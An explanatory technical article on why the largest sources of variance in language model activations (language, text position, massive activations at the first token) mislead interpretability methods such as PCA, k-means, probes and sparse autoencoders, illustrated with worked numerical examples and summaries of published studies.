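# The largest sources of variation in language model activations, and how they mislead analysis

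## Activations, variance and nuisance factors

A language model's activations are the vectors, or long lists of numbers, that it computes internally from the text it receives. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside such models, analyse activations to find out what information about the input they contain, such as whether a statement is true or what kind of task a prompt sets. But activations also vary because of nuisance factors, which affect them but are not what the analyst wants to study. These include the language and length of the text, the position of a word in it, the layout of the prompt, and a few coordinates that take extreme values. A nuisance factor can account for far more of the variation than the property of interest, and can then hide that property. If the data are badly chosen, the analyst can also mistake the nuisance factor for that property.

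### From text to activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part (also called an MLP). Attention carries information between tokens. At each position, it takes in the vectors from that position and all earlier ones. The feed-forward part works on each position separately (*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, 2026). Each part computes an update and adds it to the vector at that position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) named this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*.

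Written out, with a rescaling step left aside, the vector at one token after layer ℓ is

h(ℓ) = h(0) + [Attn(1) + MLP(1)] + … + [Attn(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)]

where h(0) is the starting vector and each bracket holds what one layer added. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, give the same formula. From here on, "activation" means this vector: the residual stream for one token after one layer. Its length is a few hundred numbers in small models and can reach tens of thousands in large ones. LLaMA-7B, an older model from Meta, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, so a prompt of 100 tokens yields 3,200 activations, or about 13 million numbers.

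Elhage and colleagues point out that information added by a layer stays in the stream unless a later layer actively deletes it. One activation can therefore hold the token's identity, the text's language, the position and whatever the model has computed about the task, all in the same 4,096 numbers. Nothing marks which part of the vector belongs to which property. The linear representation hypothesis, a common working assumption, is that each property corresponds to a direction in activation space, so that changing the property moves the vector along that direction. It holds for some properties but not others.

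### One vector per text

Labels such as "translation" or "arithmetic" apply to whole prompts, but the model computes a vector for every token. To compare prompts, an analyst has to reduce each prompt's vectors to one, which is called pooling. The simplest method is to keep only the last token's vector. Because attention draws on all earlier positions, this vector can contain information from the entire text. MacDiarmid and colleagues used this method in 2024 to build a detector for hidden backdoors in a model, as Barez and colleagues describe.

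The main alternative is to take the mean over all tokens. This weakens whatever differs from token to token and keeps what the tokens share, so it favours properties of the whole text, such as its language. A sum does the same but grows with the number of tokens, so it also depends directly on the length of the text. The maximum of each coordinate can depend on a single unusual token. The choice of pooling method, made before any analysis starts, therefore determines which nuisance factors will be large.

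### Variance and the methods that use it

The variance of a single quantity is its average squared deviation from the mean. For vectors, the total variance is the average squared distance from the mean vector, which equals the sum of the variances of the coordinates. Because distances are squared, a factor that moves activations ten times as far as another contributes a hundred times as much variance.

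Suppose now that every text belongs to a group, for example its language. The total variance then splits exactly into two parts:

total variance = Σ p(g) · ‖m(g) − m‖² + Σ p(g) · V(g)

Here p(g) is the fraction of texts in group g, m(g) is the mean activation of that group, m is the mean activation over all texts, and V(g) is the variance inside the group. The first sum is the variance between groups, which measures how far the group means lie from the overall mean. The second is the variance within groups, which remains when the group is known. A factor's variance share is the between-group variance divided by the total. Finding these shares for real activations requires measurement, but an invented example is enough to show how the common methods respond to them.

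Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which data vary most. In the step-by-step version in *A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis* (Shlens, 2014), the analyst finds the direction of largest variance, then the direction of largest variance at right angles to it, and so on until there are as many directions as coordinates. In practice, analysts compute all the directions together from the covariance matrix, a table of how much each coordinate varies and how much each pair varies together. The eigenvectors of this matrix are the principal components, and the eigenvalues are the variances along them.

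PCA uses no labels, so using it to find concepts means assuming that high variance indicates important information. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) states the usual view, that directions of high variance "carry more useful structural information". Shlens considers this a strong and sometimes incorrect assumption. It is reasonable in his tutorial's example, where cameras film a ball on a spring. The ball moves along a line, and any spread away from that line is measurement noise, so if the cameras are decent, the motion produces the largest variance. Activations don't fit this example well because different kinds of real information contribute to their variance. The direction of largest variance may be meaningful but unrelated to the analyst's question. Barez and colleagues report that in a recent benchmark PCA did worse than most other methods at detecting concepts.

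K-means clustering sorts data into k clusters, a number the analyst chooses. The algorithm assigns each point to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. The goal is to minimise the variance within clusters, although the algorithm can stop at a partition that is not the best one. Since the total variance is fixed, minimising the variance within clusters also maximises the variance between them. K-means therefore favours large factors for much the same reason as PCA does.

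Cosine similarity compares two vectors by the angle between them. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, and runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. *Beyond Explained Variance* (Marchetti, 2026) defines cosine distance as 1 minus this value. Because cosine distance ignores the vectors' lengths, it helps when some activations are much longer than others, but it doesn't correct for a nuisance factor that changes their direction.

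A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a label from activations. A linear probe multiplies the activation h by a matrix of learned weights W, adds a constant b, and turns the result into a prediction. Unlike PCA and k-means, a probe needs labelled examples, and it is trained to predict correctly regardless of how much the activations vary along the directions it uses. High accuracy on new texts shows that the label can be predicted from the activations, but not that the model uses this information.

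A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that reconstructs each activation from a few active units, called latents. The full set of latents, called the dictionary, is usually several times larger than the number of coordinates in the activation. Standard training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the activity of the latents. Researchers then inspect the texts on which a latent is active and try to work out what it represents. An SAE can represent many small factors that PCA tends to mix together, but because its error term is still a squared distance, leaving out a large factor increases the error more than leaving out a small one.

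### An example with two axes

Suppose an analyst collects prompts in English and French, each asking for either arithmetic or a summary. All four combinations are equally common, so language and task are independent. Suppose also that activations have only two coordinates. The first averages +10 for English prompts and −10 for French ones, and the second averages +1 for arithmetic and −1 for summaries. Everything else about the prompt adds normally distributed noise with a variance of 1 to each coordinate.

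| Source of variation | Axis | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 1 | 100 | 97% |
| Task | 2 | 1 | 1% |
| Noise | 1 and 2 | 2 | 2% |
| Total | | 103 | 100% |

Language contributes 100 to the variance because every text lies 10 units from the overall mean on axis 1, and 10² = 100. The task contributes 1 by the same calculation.

The analyst, who is interested in tasks, runs PCA. Because the factors and the noise are all independent, the covariance matrix is diagonal, with entries 101 and 2. The first principal component is axis 1, with 98% of the variance. It separates English from French but carries no information about the task. The second component is axis 2, with only 2% of the variance, half of which is noise. An analyst who keeps components until they explain 95% of the variance, a common kind of rule, would keep only the first and discard all the information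 about the task.

Plotting both components would not help much either. The two task means on axis 2 are two standard deviations apart, and at that distance two equal bell curves combine into a curve with a single peak. The plot would show two clouds, one per language, with no visible gap between the tasks within either cloud.

K-means with two clusters gives the same result. Splitting the texts by language leaves a within-cluster variance of 103 − 100 = 3, while splitting them by task leaves 102. The best split along axis 2, which ignores the labels and divides the texts at zero, still leaves about 101.6. The clusters therefore match the languages almost perfectly, and each contains as much arithmetic as summarising. Language also dominates cosine similarity. Without noise, an English arithmetic prompt has a similarity of 0.98 with an English summary and −0.98 with a French arithmetic prompt.

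The activations still contain information about the task. If the analyst asks for four clusters, the best solution splits each language cloud in two across axis 2, and the splits match the task labels for about 84% of texts. But nobody knows beforehand how many clusters to ask for. Each additional independent two-way factor that is larger than the task doubles the number needed, and real text has several such factors.

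The task is much easier to recover with a probe trained on task labels, which learns to use axis 2 and, given enough examples, to ignore axis 1, which is unrelated to the label. The probe reaches the same 84%, and no classifier could do better, because the noise makes the two tasks overlap. This limit doesn't depend on language. If language moved axis 1 by 1,000 instead of 10, the task would account for about one millionth of the variance, and the ideal probe would still be right 84% of the time.

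### Swamping and confounding

PCA and k-means missed the category in this example because of swamping, which occurs when a nuisance factor with large variance hides a smaller category from a method that looks for the largest variation. This happened even though the data were perfectly balanced. More texts would not have helped, because each factor's share of the variance would have stayed the same.

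Confounding is a different failure, in which a nuisance factor correlates with the label in the data, so a method can use the factor in place of the concept. This could not happen in the example, because both tasks were equally common in both languages. Had most of the arithmetic been in English and most of the summaries in French, a probe could have predicted the task from axis 1, and testing it on similar data would not have exposed the problem. Barez and colleagues note that word frequency correlates with part of speech, so a probe for part of speech may detect frequency instead.

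Swamping depends on how much variance a factor has, whereas confounding depends on which properties occur together in the data. A factor with very little variance can confound a probe if it predicts the label, while one with enormous variance can leave the probe unharmed if it is independent of the label. Labels help against swamping because they direct the method to the small category, but they don't help against confounding, because a probe can fit them by using the wrong property. Avoiding confounding requires data where one property occurs without the other, such as arithmetic in French.

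Both failures can occur together. If language and task are correlated, the first principal component still captures language, but it also separates the tasks. An analyst who colours the plot by task will see two clean clusters and may well conclude that the component represents task.

Whether language is a nuisance factor depends on the question being studied. For a study of how models represent French and English, axis 1 is the target and the task is a nuisance factor, though a small and harmless one. Researchers can treat the same property both ways in one paper. In *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025) applied PCA to activations from LLaMA-7B and GPT-2 Large on passages from old books. To see how activations change from layer to layer, they averaged over all positions in the text, which removed the variation due to position.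 To study position itself, they averaged over texts and layers instead.

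## How variance is divided, and why it does not measure importance

The two-axis example used invented numbers. In real activations, a property's share of the variance depends on which texts an analyst collects, how the analyst groups them and which layer the activations come from, so published figures can differ widely without any being wrong. A large share also does not mean that the model relies heavily on that property.

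### Variance around the next token

Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, measured how variance divides in 14 language models from three families: OpenAI's GPT-2, EleutherAI's Pythia and Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The models have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Neural collapse is a pattern in image classifiers in which the activations of all pictures in a class shrink towards a single point late in training. In language models, a wide spread remains within each class. Abrahao argues that this spread is stored information, whereas researchers have commonly read it as unfinished shrinking.

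Abrahao ran each model on English Wikipedia articles, took the activations from the next-to-last layer, and grouped the positions by the token that came next. All positions just before "river" form one group, for instance, and all those just before "of" another. The main run covered the roughly 500 tokens that came next at least 50 times. K-means then sorted the mean activations of these groups into ten clusters, which Abrahao calls categories. Applying the two-part split from the previous section twice gives three parts:

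total variance = Σ p(c) · V(c) + Σ p(c) · ‖m(c) − m(k)‖² + Σ q(k) · ‖m(k) − m‖²

Here p(c) is the fraction of positions at which token c comes next, and m(c) and V(c) are the mean and variance of the activations at those positions. In the second sum, m(k) is the mean of the category that contains c. In the third, q(k) is the fraction of positions in category k, and m is the overall mean. The first sum is the variance among contexts with the same next token. The second comes from differences between tokens in the same category, and the third from differences between categories.

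| Model | Contexts with the same next token | Tokens within a category | Categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 90.5% | 5.1% | 4.3% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 78.8% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 68.8% | 3.6% | 27.6% |
| Pythia-70M | 82.5% | 8.8% | 8.7% |
| Pythia-1B | 91.4% | 3.9% | 4.7% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 88.5% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 84.7% | 7.9% | 7.4% |

In 13 of the 14 models, context accounts for 79–91% of the variance, token identity for 4–13% and categories for 4–12%. The exception is GPT-2 XL, where the category share reaches 28%. Its category means lie almost on one line, and Abrahao treats the model as a degenerate case. The division barely changed when Abrahao raised the number of tokens from about 500 to about 25,000, and it shows no consistent trend with model size. Grouping tokens by part of speech instead of by k-means gave similar shares. A sample from the Pile, a mixed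 collection of web pages, books and code, also gave similar shares, with context accounting for 83–87%.

These categories are clusters of next tokens that partly match parts of speech, not tasks, and the Wikipedia articles contain no prompts asking for arithmetic or a summary. In a corpus with such prompts, most of the difference between tasks would probably fall into the context share, along with topic, position, length and everything else about the preceding text. The 79–91% figure is therefore not the share of nuisance factors. It also doesn't measure how much of the context variance any one property explains, and language contributes almost nothing to it because nearly all the text is English.

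Part of the context share also comes from grouping activations by the next token. The model computes each activation without access to that token, which is often hard to predict. It may have predicted quite different words at two positions that are both followed by "river". Activations in the same group therefore vary a lot, whatever the model stores.

Grouping activations by the current word gives the word a larger share of the variance. *Everyone Was Right* (Houghton, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied words that occur in two grammatical classes, such as "walk" as a noun and a verb, in six models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The word itself accounted for 19–38% of the variance and its grammatical class for only 1–3%. Another 2–8% was specific to the combination of word and class, such as what "walk" as a verb shares neither with other verbs nor with "walk" as a noun. The remaining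 56–72% depended on the context. *Priors in Time* (2025) instead divides variance by how much of an activation can be reconstructed from those of earlier tokens.

### Clusters in data without groups

Abrahao also checked whether the ten categories are real groups. A common test measures how tight clusters are relative to the distances between them, then compares the result with that for randomly shuffled groups. The k-means clusters were 20 to 31 times tighter than shuffled ones for the frequent tokens and 703 to 865 times tighter for the full vocabulary, which looks like strong evidence of structure.

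These ratios mostly reflect how k-means works. Abrahao replaced the token means with random points from a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance matrix. These points have no groups, yet k-means produced ratios of 12 to 25 and 458 to 769. The ratios for the real data were only 1.1 to 1.75 times as high. When a cloud of points is longer in some directions than in others, k-means cuts it across the long directions, so the pieces are far tighter than random selections from the whole cloud.

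The control is strict because real categories help to create the long directions, and the random points share those directions. The factor therefore understates how much structure the models have learned. Still, a large gap between k-means clusters and shuffled groups is weak evidence that the clusters correspond to real categories, so an analyst who finds "task clusters" in activations needs the same control.

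### When the task explains most of the variance

*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (Yan, Yang and Zhong, 2026) reports figures that seem to contradict Abrahao's. Late in the context, the task and the current token together explained more than 90% of the variance in activations, and in some layers more than 99%.

The models and data were very different, however. Yan and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch, with 6 or 16 layers and activations of 128 numbers, on synthetic sequences. In the simplest experiment, each sequence recorded the rolls of one of three biased dice, and the "task" was the identity of the die, which the model had to infer from the rolls. In a second experiment, each task was a table of transition probabilities between six symbols. In a third, it was a set of weights for a linear regression.

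| Data | Variance left after task and current token, by layer |
|---|---|
| Dice | 0.4–2.5% |
| Symbol sequences | 0.5–7.1% |
| Linear regression | 4.0–8.4% |

So little variance is left because the data contain almost no information beyond which die was rolled. Once the model has identified the die, the earlier rolls are of no further use in predicting the next one, and the sequences have no topic, style or language. The comparison also uses only activations at the end of the context, so position does not vary. Earlier in the sequence, when the model has seen too few rolls to identify the die reliably, more variance remains.

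Another experiment shows how much this depends on the data. Yan and colleagues hid strings of balanced brackets among random characters, so that the model had to keep track of brackets far back in the text. The number of brackets still open, an obvious summary of this history, left 58–84% of the variance unexplained, whereas the entire sequence of brackets so far left about 3%. Ordinary text is probably closer to this case than to the dice, because a detail from many sentences earlier can matter.

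Shares also change from layer to layer. In the experiment with symbol sequences, Yan and colleagues first accounted for the variance explained by the current token and the model's output scores. The task label then explained 3–5% of the remaining variance in the first two layers, about 70% in the middle two and 42% in the last. They found a related pattern in pretrained models with up to 8 billion parameters, using prompts for word tasks such as giving antonyms or translating into French. In 11 of the 12 models, the part of the activation along task directions was largest at middle depth.

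*LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (2026) found a similar pattern when models solved the same 20 problems in several programming languages. The program's function accounted for more variance than the programming language in the middle layers, while the language accounted for more in earlier and later layers. An analyst who looks only at the last layers could therefore miss that activations vary mainly with function halfway through the model. None of these studies measured how much variance human task categories, such as translation or summarising, account for in a realistic mixture of prompts.

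### Shares depend on the sample

Even with one model, one layer and one way of grouping, an analyst can change the shares by changing the mixture of texts. Suppose that a factor has two values, such as English and French, that a fraction f of the texts has the first value, and that the mean activations for the two values are a distance d apart. The overall mean lies on the line between them, at a distance of (1 − f)d from the first and fd from the second. The variance between the groups is therefore

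f · (1 − f)² · d² + (1 − f) · f² · d² = f(1 − f) · d²

This is largest when f is one half and shrinks towards zero as either value becomes rare. In the two-axis example, the language means are 20 units apart, so d² = 400. With equal numbers of English and French texts, language contributes 0.25 × 400 = 100. If only 5% of the texts are French, it contributes 0.0475 × 400 = 19. The task still contributes 1 and the noise 2, as long as both tasks stay equally common within each language.

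| French texts | Variance from language | Total variance | Language share | Task share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 103 | 97% | 1% |
| 5% | 19 | 22 | 86% | 5% |
| 1% | 4 | 7 | 57% | 14% |
| 0% | 0 | 3 | 0% | 33% |

The model is the same in every row, and so is the effect of each property on its activations. The task share rises from 1% to 33% only because the dataset contains fewer French texts. A result such as "language explains 97% of the variance" therefore depends on the dataset as well as the model. The distance between the group means, relative to the spread within the groups, is better for comparing studies because it doesn't depend on how common each group is.

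A nuisance factor has to become very rare before it stops obscuring the task. The first principal component remains the language axis until French makes up only about one text in 400. Removing French solves the problem in this example, but the analyst then cannot learn whether the model represents the tasks in the same way in both languages.

The shares also depend on how the coordinates are scaled. Houghton and colleagues divided each coordinate by its standard deviation before calculating shares, because a few coordinates with extreme values, which the next section discusses, would otherwise have dominated the result. This gives every coordinate the same total variance, so their percentages are not directly comparable with shares of the raw variance.

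The number of examples per group also affects how much variance a grouping appears to explain. A mean over a few examples still contains some of their random variation, which makes groups look further apart than they are. With 10 examples per group, about a tenth of the within-group variance is added to the variance between the measured means. Houghton and colleagues corrected for this by splitting the examples for each word in half, estimating every effect separately in both halves, and counting only what the halves had in common. Without such a correction, a grouping with many small groups can appear to explain a good deal of variance even if its labels are random.

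### Equal roles, unequal variance

Even if a property's share of the variance is correct for a given sample, it might not show how much the property matters to the model. This is hard to test in a language model because nobody knows in advance how important each property should be. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, instead trained small networks in which two properties, or features, had equally important roles by design.

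In the main experiment, a feed-forward network received 32 inputs, each 0 or 1, and produced two outputs. The first output had to copy one of the inputs, which is easy. The second had to indicate whether the number of ones among four other inputs was odd, which is hard because changing any one of the four reverses the answer. The features were independent, and each determined exactly one output. After training, the network got both outputs right on every new input.

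Lampinen and colleagues then measured how much of the variance in the last layer before the outputs each feature explained. For a feature with two values, this is the between-group share. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up written for neuroscientists, reports that the easy feature explained over 50% and the hard one only around 5%. By this layer the network has already computed both answers and reads them out in the same simple way, so the tenfold gap doesn't reflect any difference in their importance to the outputs.

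The gap opened gradually. The network learned the easy feature almost immediately, but that feature's variance kept growing long afterwards, especially fast while the network was learning the hard one.

In the 2024 paper, Lampinen and colleagues test several explanations. One is the order of learning, since networks usually learn easy features first. When they trained a network on the hard feature before introducing the easy one, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still dominated.

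Another part of the explanation is that a network can compute a complex feature in more ways than a simple one. For example, it can work out whether exactly one of two inputs is on by checking for "either but not both", or by checking for "the first without the second" and "the second without the first". These methods leave different intermediate results in the activations, so some of the variance that serves the complex feature isn't explained by its final value. To count this variance, the researchers measured how much all 16 possible patterns of the four relevant inputs explained together. The gap closed only when they also trained the complex feature first.

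In another experiment, features present in a tenth of the examples explained less variance than features present in half of them, even though the network computed the rarer ones perfectly. Lampinen and colleagues point out that a network gets more training on common features and learns them earlier. But part of the difference must follow from the formula above, since f(1 − f) is 0.09 for a feature present in 10% of examples and 0.25 for one present in half. The rarer feature's variance would be almost two thirds smaller even if the network represented both equally strongly.

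The same researchers trained small transformers to read a string of letters and report several of its features one after another. Features reported earlier tended to explain more variance in the final layer. In transformers trained on English sentences from an artificial grammar, the number of possible values a feature had also mattered. The identity of the noun in a certain role explained far more variance than whether the noun was singular or plural.

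Features that are easier to learn are not always represented more strongly. Image networks with residual connections, which add each layer's output to a running sum as transformers do, represented an object's shape more strongly than its colour, although colour was easier to learn. Training with the Adam optimizer, a standard training algorithm, and moderate dropout, which switches off random units during training, left the harder feature represented slightly more strongly by the end. In transformers that read strings of brackets, nesting depth explained the most variance in the part that processes the input, while a simpler feature explained the most near the output. An analyst therefore can't correct for the bias by assuming that every small component represents something complex.

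These networks were all small and learned artificial tasks, so the figures of 50% and 5% don't apply to language models. But the experiments show that two features can matter equally to the output while one has ten times the variance of the other.

### Small components that matter

In the main experiment, Lampinen and colleagues confirmed that the network used the low-variance component. They took the average difference between activations with and without the hard feature, and added it to or subtracted it from the activations for new inputs. This reversed the network's answer about the hard feature for every input and left its answers about the easy feature unchanged, except when the added vector was extremely large. The hard feature needed a smaller change than the easy one because the activations for its two values were closer together.

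Houghton and colleagues found similar evidence in language models. Grammatical class and its combinations with particular words explained only a small part of the variance. Yet even after they removed the direction that separates nouns from verbs in general, a linear probe could still tell a word's noun uses from its verb uses with 94% accuracy in the largest Pythia model they tested (chance is 50%). As with any probe, this doesn't show that the model uses the information.

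*Variance Is Not Importance* (Salfati, 2026) tested more directly whether GPT-2 uses low-variance directions, by removing them while the model was running. After an early layer, two of the 768 principal components held 90% of the variance. Salfati kept only the largest components in the middle layers and measured perplexity. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

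| Components kept | Variance kept | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 768 (all) | 100% | 47 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 |
| 64 | about 99% | 524 |
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 |

Discarding a thousandth of the variance tripled the perplexity, and a version of the model that kept 95% of the variance was useless. So the model depends on directions in which its activations vary very little. Salfati also concludes that the high-variance directions are not the important ones, but the experiment can't show this because it never removed those directions. In a separate test, GPT-2 was about equally sensitive to small disturbances in all 768 directions, which fits the narrower conclusion that variance is a poor guide to importance.

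### Consequences for PCA, regression and similarity

This affects PCA most directly. In the network with one easy and one hard feature, a plot of the first two principal components shows two clean clusters that correspond entirely to the easy feature. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only those two components, the network's accuracy was still perfect on the easy feature but at chance on the hard one. Accuracy on the hard feature rose above chance only when they kept at least four components. In networks trained on more easy features, the hard one moved to still later components. The nonlinear plotting method t-SNE, which is designed to keep neighbouring points together, did somewhat better when there were few easy features, but with enough of them it also failed to show the hard one.

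Regression can mislead in a less visible way when researchers use it to judge how well they understand a system. The easy feature alone explains more than half of the variance in this network's activations. Adding the hard feature explains only about five percentage points more, but an explanation that omits it misses one of the two things the network computes. The 2025 follow-up raises the same concern about comparing AI models with brains, since a model might predict most of the variance in brain recordings from simple features and miss the computations that interest researchers most.

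Representational similarity analysis compares two systems by calculating the distance between the activations for every pair of inputs in each system, then correlating the two sets of distances. Because large factors determine most of the distances, they also determine the result. A network trained on both an easy feature and a hard one looked very similar to a network trained only on the easy feature and very different from one trained only on the hard feature. Networks trained on the same hard tasks even looked less similar to each other than to networks that had learned easier tasks from the same inputs. Using cosine distance instead of ordinary distance gave much the same result.

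High variance can also affect methods that use labels. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the activations to predict a label that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. They then tested the classifiers on examples where the two features disagreed. The classifiers relied on both features about equally if both had predicted the label weakly in training, but mostly followed the easy one if both had predicted it strongly. When two properties predict a label in the training data, a probe may therefore learn the one with more variance, even if the analyst is looking for the other.

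## Outlier coordinates, first tokens and word frequency

In the middle layers of most language models, the largest share of the variance comes from extreme values in a few coordinates at a few tokens. Researchers call these values massive activations. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) gives the usual definition, a value above 100 and at least 1,000 times the median in its layer. Massive activations occur mostly at the first token, whose activation vector can become thousands of times as long as those of other tokens. If the data include first tokens, the first principal component may do little more than separate them from the rest.

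### How the first token becomes so large

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces the process in Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen models. It starts with attention. The first token has no earlier tokens to attend to, so it attends only to itself. Attention at this position therefore multiplies the activation by a matrix that is the same for every prompt. In the early layers, this turns the first token's activation towards a particular direction, s.

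An early feed-forward part then amplifies the component along s. In these models, the feed-forward part computes two sets of weighted sums of its input, multiplies them together pairwise, and maps the products back into the residual stream. Because of the multiplication, the output can grow with the square of the input. For a few coordinates k, Sun and colleagues found that it is approximately

output(k) ≈ λ(k) · (s · h)²

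Here h is the activation after rescaling to a standard length, s · h is its component along s, and λ(k) is an unusually large constant. Most tokens have almost no component along s, so the amplifier barely affects them. The first token has a large component along s, and its values in these coordinates jump into the hundreds or thousands. In Llama 2 7B, this happens in the second of 32 layers.

The values then persist in the residual stream because the middle layers add amounts 100 to 1,000 times smaller to these coordinates. This lasts until a late layer, the 31st in Llama 2 7B, adds values of similar size and opposite sign.

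Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, find the same sudden jump in Qwen3-4B and attribute part of it to the rescaling step just before the feed-forward part. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, report that Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B instead build up massive activations in several stages. In Gemma 7B, all tokens start with large activations, and the first token stands out because the others shrink.

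The resulting vector hardly depends on the text. Later tokens cannot influence the first one, so its activation depends only on which token comes first. Many models place the same start marker before every text, which makes the vector identical. Qwen3-4B has no such marker, but Shi and colleagues found that the vector points in almost the same direction for different inputs. The extreme coordinates all respond to the same direction s, so they grow in nearly fixed ratios. They are also so large that differences between words barely affect the vector's direction. When Sun and colleagues tried every token in the vocabularies of seven models as the first token, over 98% developed massive activations.

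Full stops and line breaks later in a text can go through the same process. In the early layers they attend mainly to themselves, much like the first token.

### One token, one direction

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues proved that a single very long activation forces most of the squared length in a text into one direction. Take the activations of all tokens in a text at one layer. For any direction, one can square each token's component along it and add up the results. The largest total that any direction achieves is the largest squared singular value, σ₁². The theorem gives a lower bound for it:

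σ₁² ≥ M + αR

M is the squared norm (length) of the first token's activation, and R is the sum of the squared norms of all the other tokens' activations. α, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the other activations line up with the first. It is the average of cos²θ over those other activations, weighted by squared norm, where θ is the angle between each one and the first token's activation.

The bound follows from projecting every token onto the first token's direction. The first token contributes its full squared norm, M, and every other token contributes its squared norm times cos²θ, for a total of M + αR. The leading direction accounts for at least as much squared norm as any other direction, so its share of the total, M + R, is at least (M + αR)/(M + R).

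Suppose a text has 512 tokens, the first with norm 1,000 and the other 511 with norm 10. The first token's squared norm is M = 1,000,000, and the others' squared norms add up to R = 511 × 100 = 51,100. Even if all the others are at right angles to the first (α = 0), the leading direction holds 1,000,000 / 1,051,100, or 95%, of the total squared norm. If the first token's norm is 10,000, the share is 99.95%.

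To test whether massive activations cause this concentration in practice, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed the first layer's feed-forward output at the first token of Llama 3 8B. The first token's norm then stayed within twice that of the other tokens, instead of reaching hundreds of times theirs. They also measured the entropy of the squared singular values, which is zero when all the activations lie along one direction. The entropy normally fell to 0.02 bits, but with the output removed it stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 bits.

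In a normal run, 85–100% of the attention heads, the units that carry out attention in parallel, directed a large part of their attention to the first token, a pattern called an attention sink. After the same intervention, no head did. In some other models, however, the sinks remained when the concentration disappeared.

### Subtracting the mean or dropping the token

The theorem concerns raw activations, whereas PCA first subtracts the mean. This subtraction barely changes the first token's vector, even though that vector is the same in every text, because the mean is taken over all tokens and only one in 512 is a first token. In the example, the first token contributes a vector of norm 1,000 / 512 ≈ 2 to the mean. Subtracting it reduces the first token's norm from 1,000 to about 998 and shifts every other token's activation by about 2.

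Collecting more texts doesn't change this, because each one adds another first token and 511 ordinary ones. With f = 1/512 and a distance of about 1,000, the formula for two groups from the previous section, f(1 − f)d², gives a variance of about 1,949 between first tokens and the rest. Variation among the other tokens adds about 100 if their mean is near zero, so the difference between first tokens and the rest still accounts for 95% of the variance.

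In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) measured the first principal component's share of the variance in the middle-layer activations of several models on Wikipedia text, after subtracting the mean.

| Model | Variance along the first component |
|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% |
| GPT-2 | 97.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.9% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.4% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.7% |
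| Pythia-160M | 93.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 78.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.0% |

Salfati's finding that two components held 90% of the variance in GPT-2 probably has the same cause.

Dropping the first token from the example leaves 511 activations of norm 10, and the dominant direction disappears. In Llama-3.1-8B, this step reduced the first component's share from 97% to 3%. But in Qwen-2.5-7B the share stayed at 99.7%, presumably because other tokens also have massive activations. Checking the norms of all tokens is therefore safer than assuming that only the first is unusual. Ning and colleagues left out the first token and scaled every activation to unit length before running PCA, which limits the influence of any other activations with very large norms.

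The first token's effect depends on how activations are pooled. Keeping only the last token's activation excludes the first token's. Averaging over all tokens includes it, with a weight that shrinks as the text gets longer. In the example, the first token's vector contributes 20 units to the average over a 50-token prompt but only 2 over a 500-token prompt. A vector that is the same in every text can therefore produce a large difference between the averages for short and long texts.

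Massive activations also distort the scores of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance, but only 67% of the variance outside the first component. The first component is easy to reconstruct and accounts for almost all of the explained variance.

The researchers also ranked latents by how much worse the model's predictions became without them. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 had no counterpart in an SAE trained from a different random starting point, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. Different SAEs had represented the same large component using different latents. When Delisle and Tan removed the component before training and added it back afterwards, 73–99.5% of the top latents in the affected models had counterparts.

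### Why models develop massive activations

Several accounts from 2026 differ on whether massive activations have a function. Most start from the attention sink. A head's attention weights must sum to one, so the head has to assign them even when no earlier token is relevant. Every later token can attend to the first token, and heads read almost no information from it, so attending to it has almost no effect. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues argue that massive activations help limit the mixing of information between tokens in the middle layers.

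Sun and colleagues consider massive activations largely a by-product of the standard pre-norm design, which rescales the input to each attention and feed-forward layer but not the residual stream, so large values can accumulate there. The researchers trained variants of a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch and recorded the largest activation and the share of attention heads with a sink in each.

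| Change | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46% | 3,818 |
| Extra rescaling after each part | 9.8 | 45% | 520 |
| Bounded function instead of rescaling | 10.0 | 61% | 153 |
| Input-dependent gate on attention | 10.0 | 5% | 202 |
| Training only on predictions late in the text | 10.1 | 13% | 38,470 |

The second and third rows show that sinks can exist without massive activations, and the last shows that massive activations can grow while most sinks disappear. Perplexity hardly changes, so a model can predict text about as well without massive activations. Ordinary models might still use them for something that the modified designs achieve in another way.

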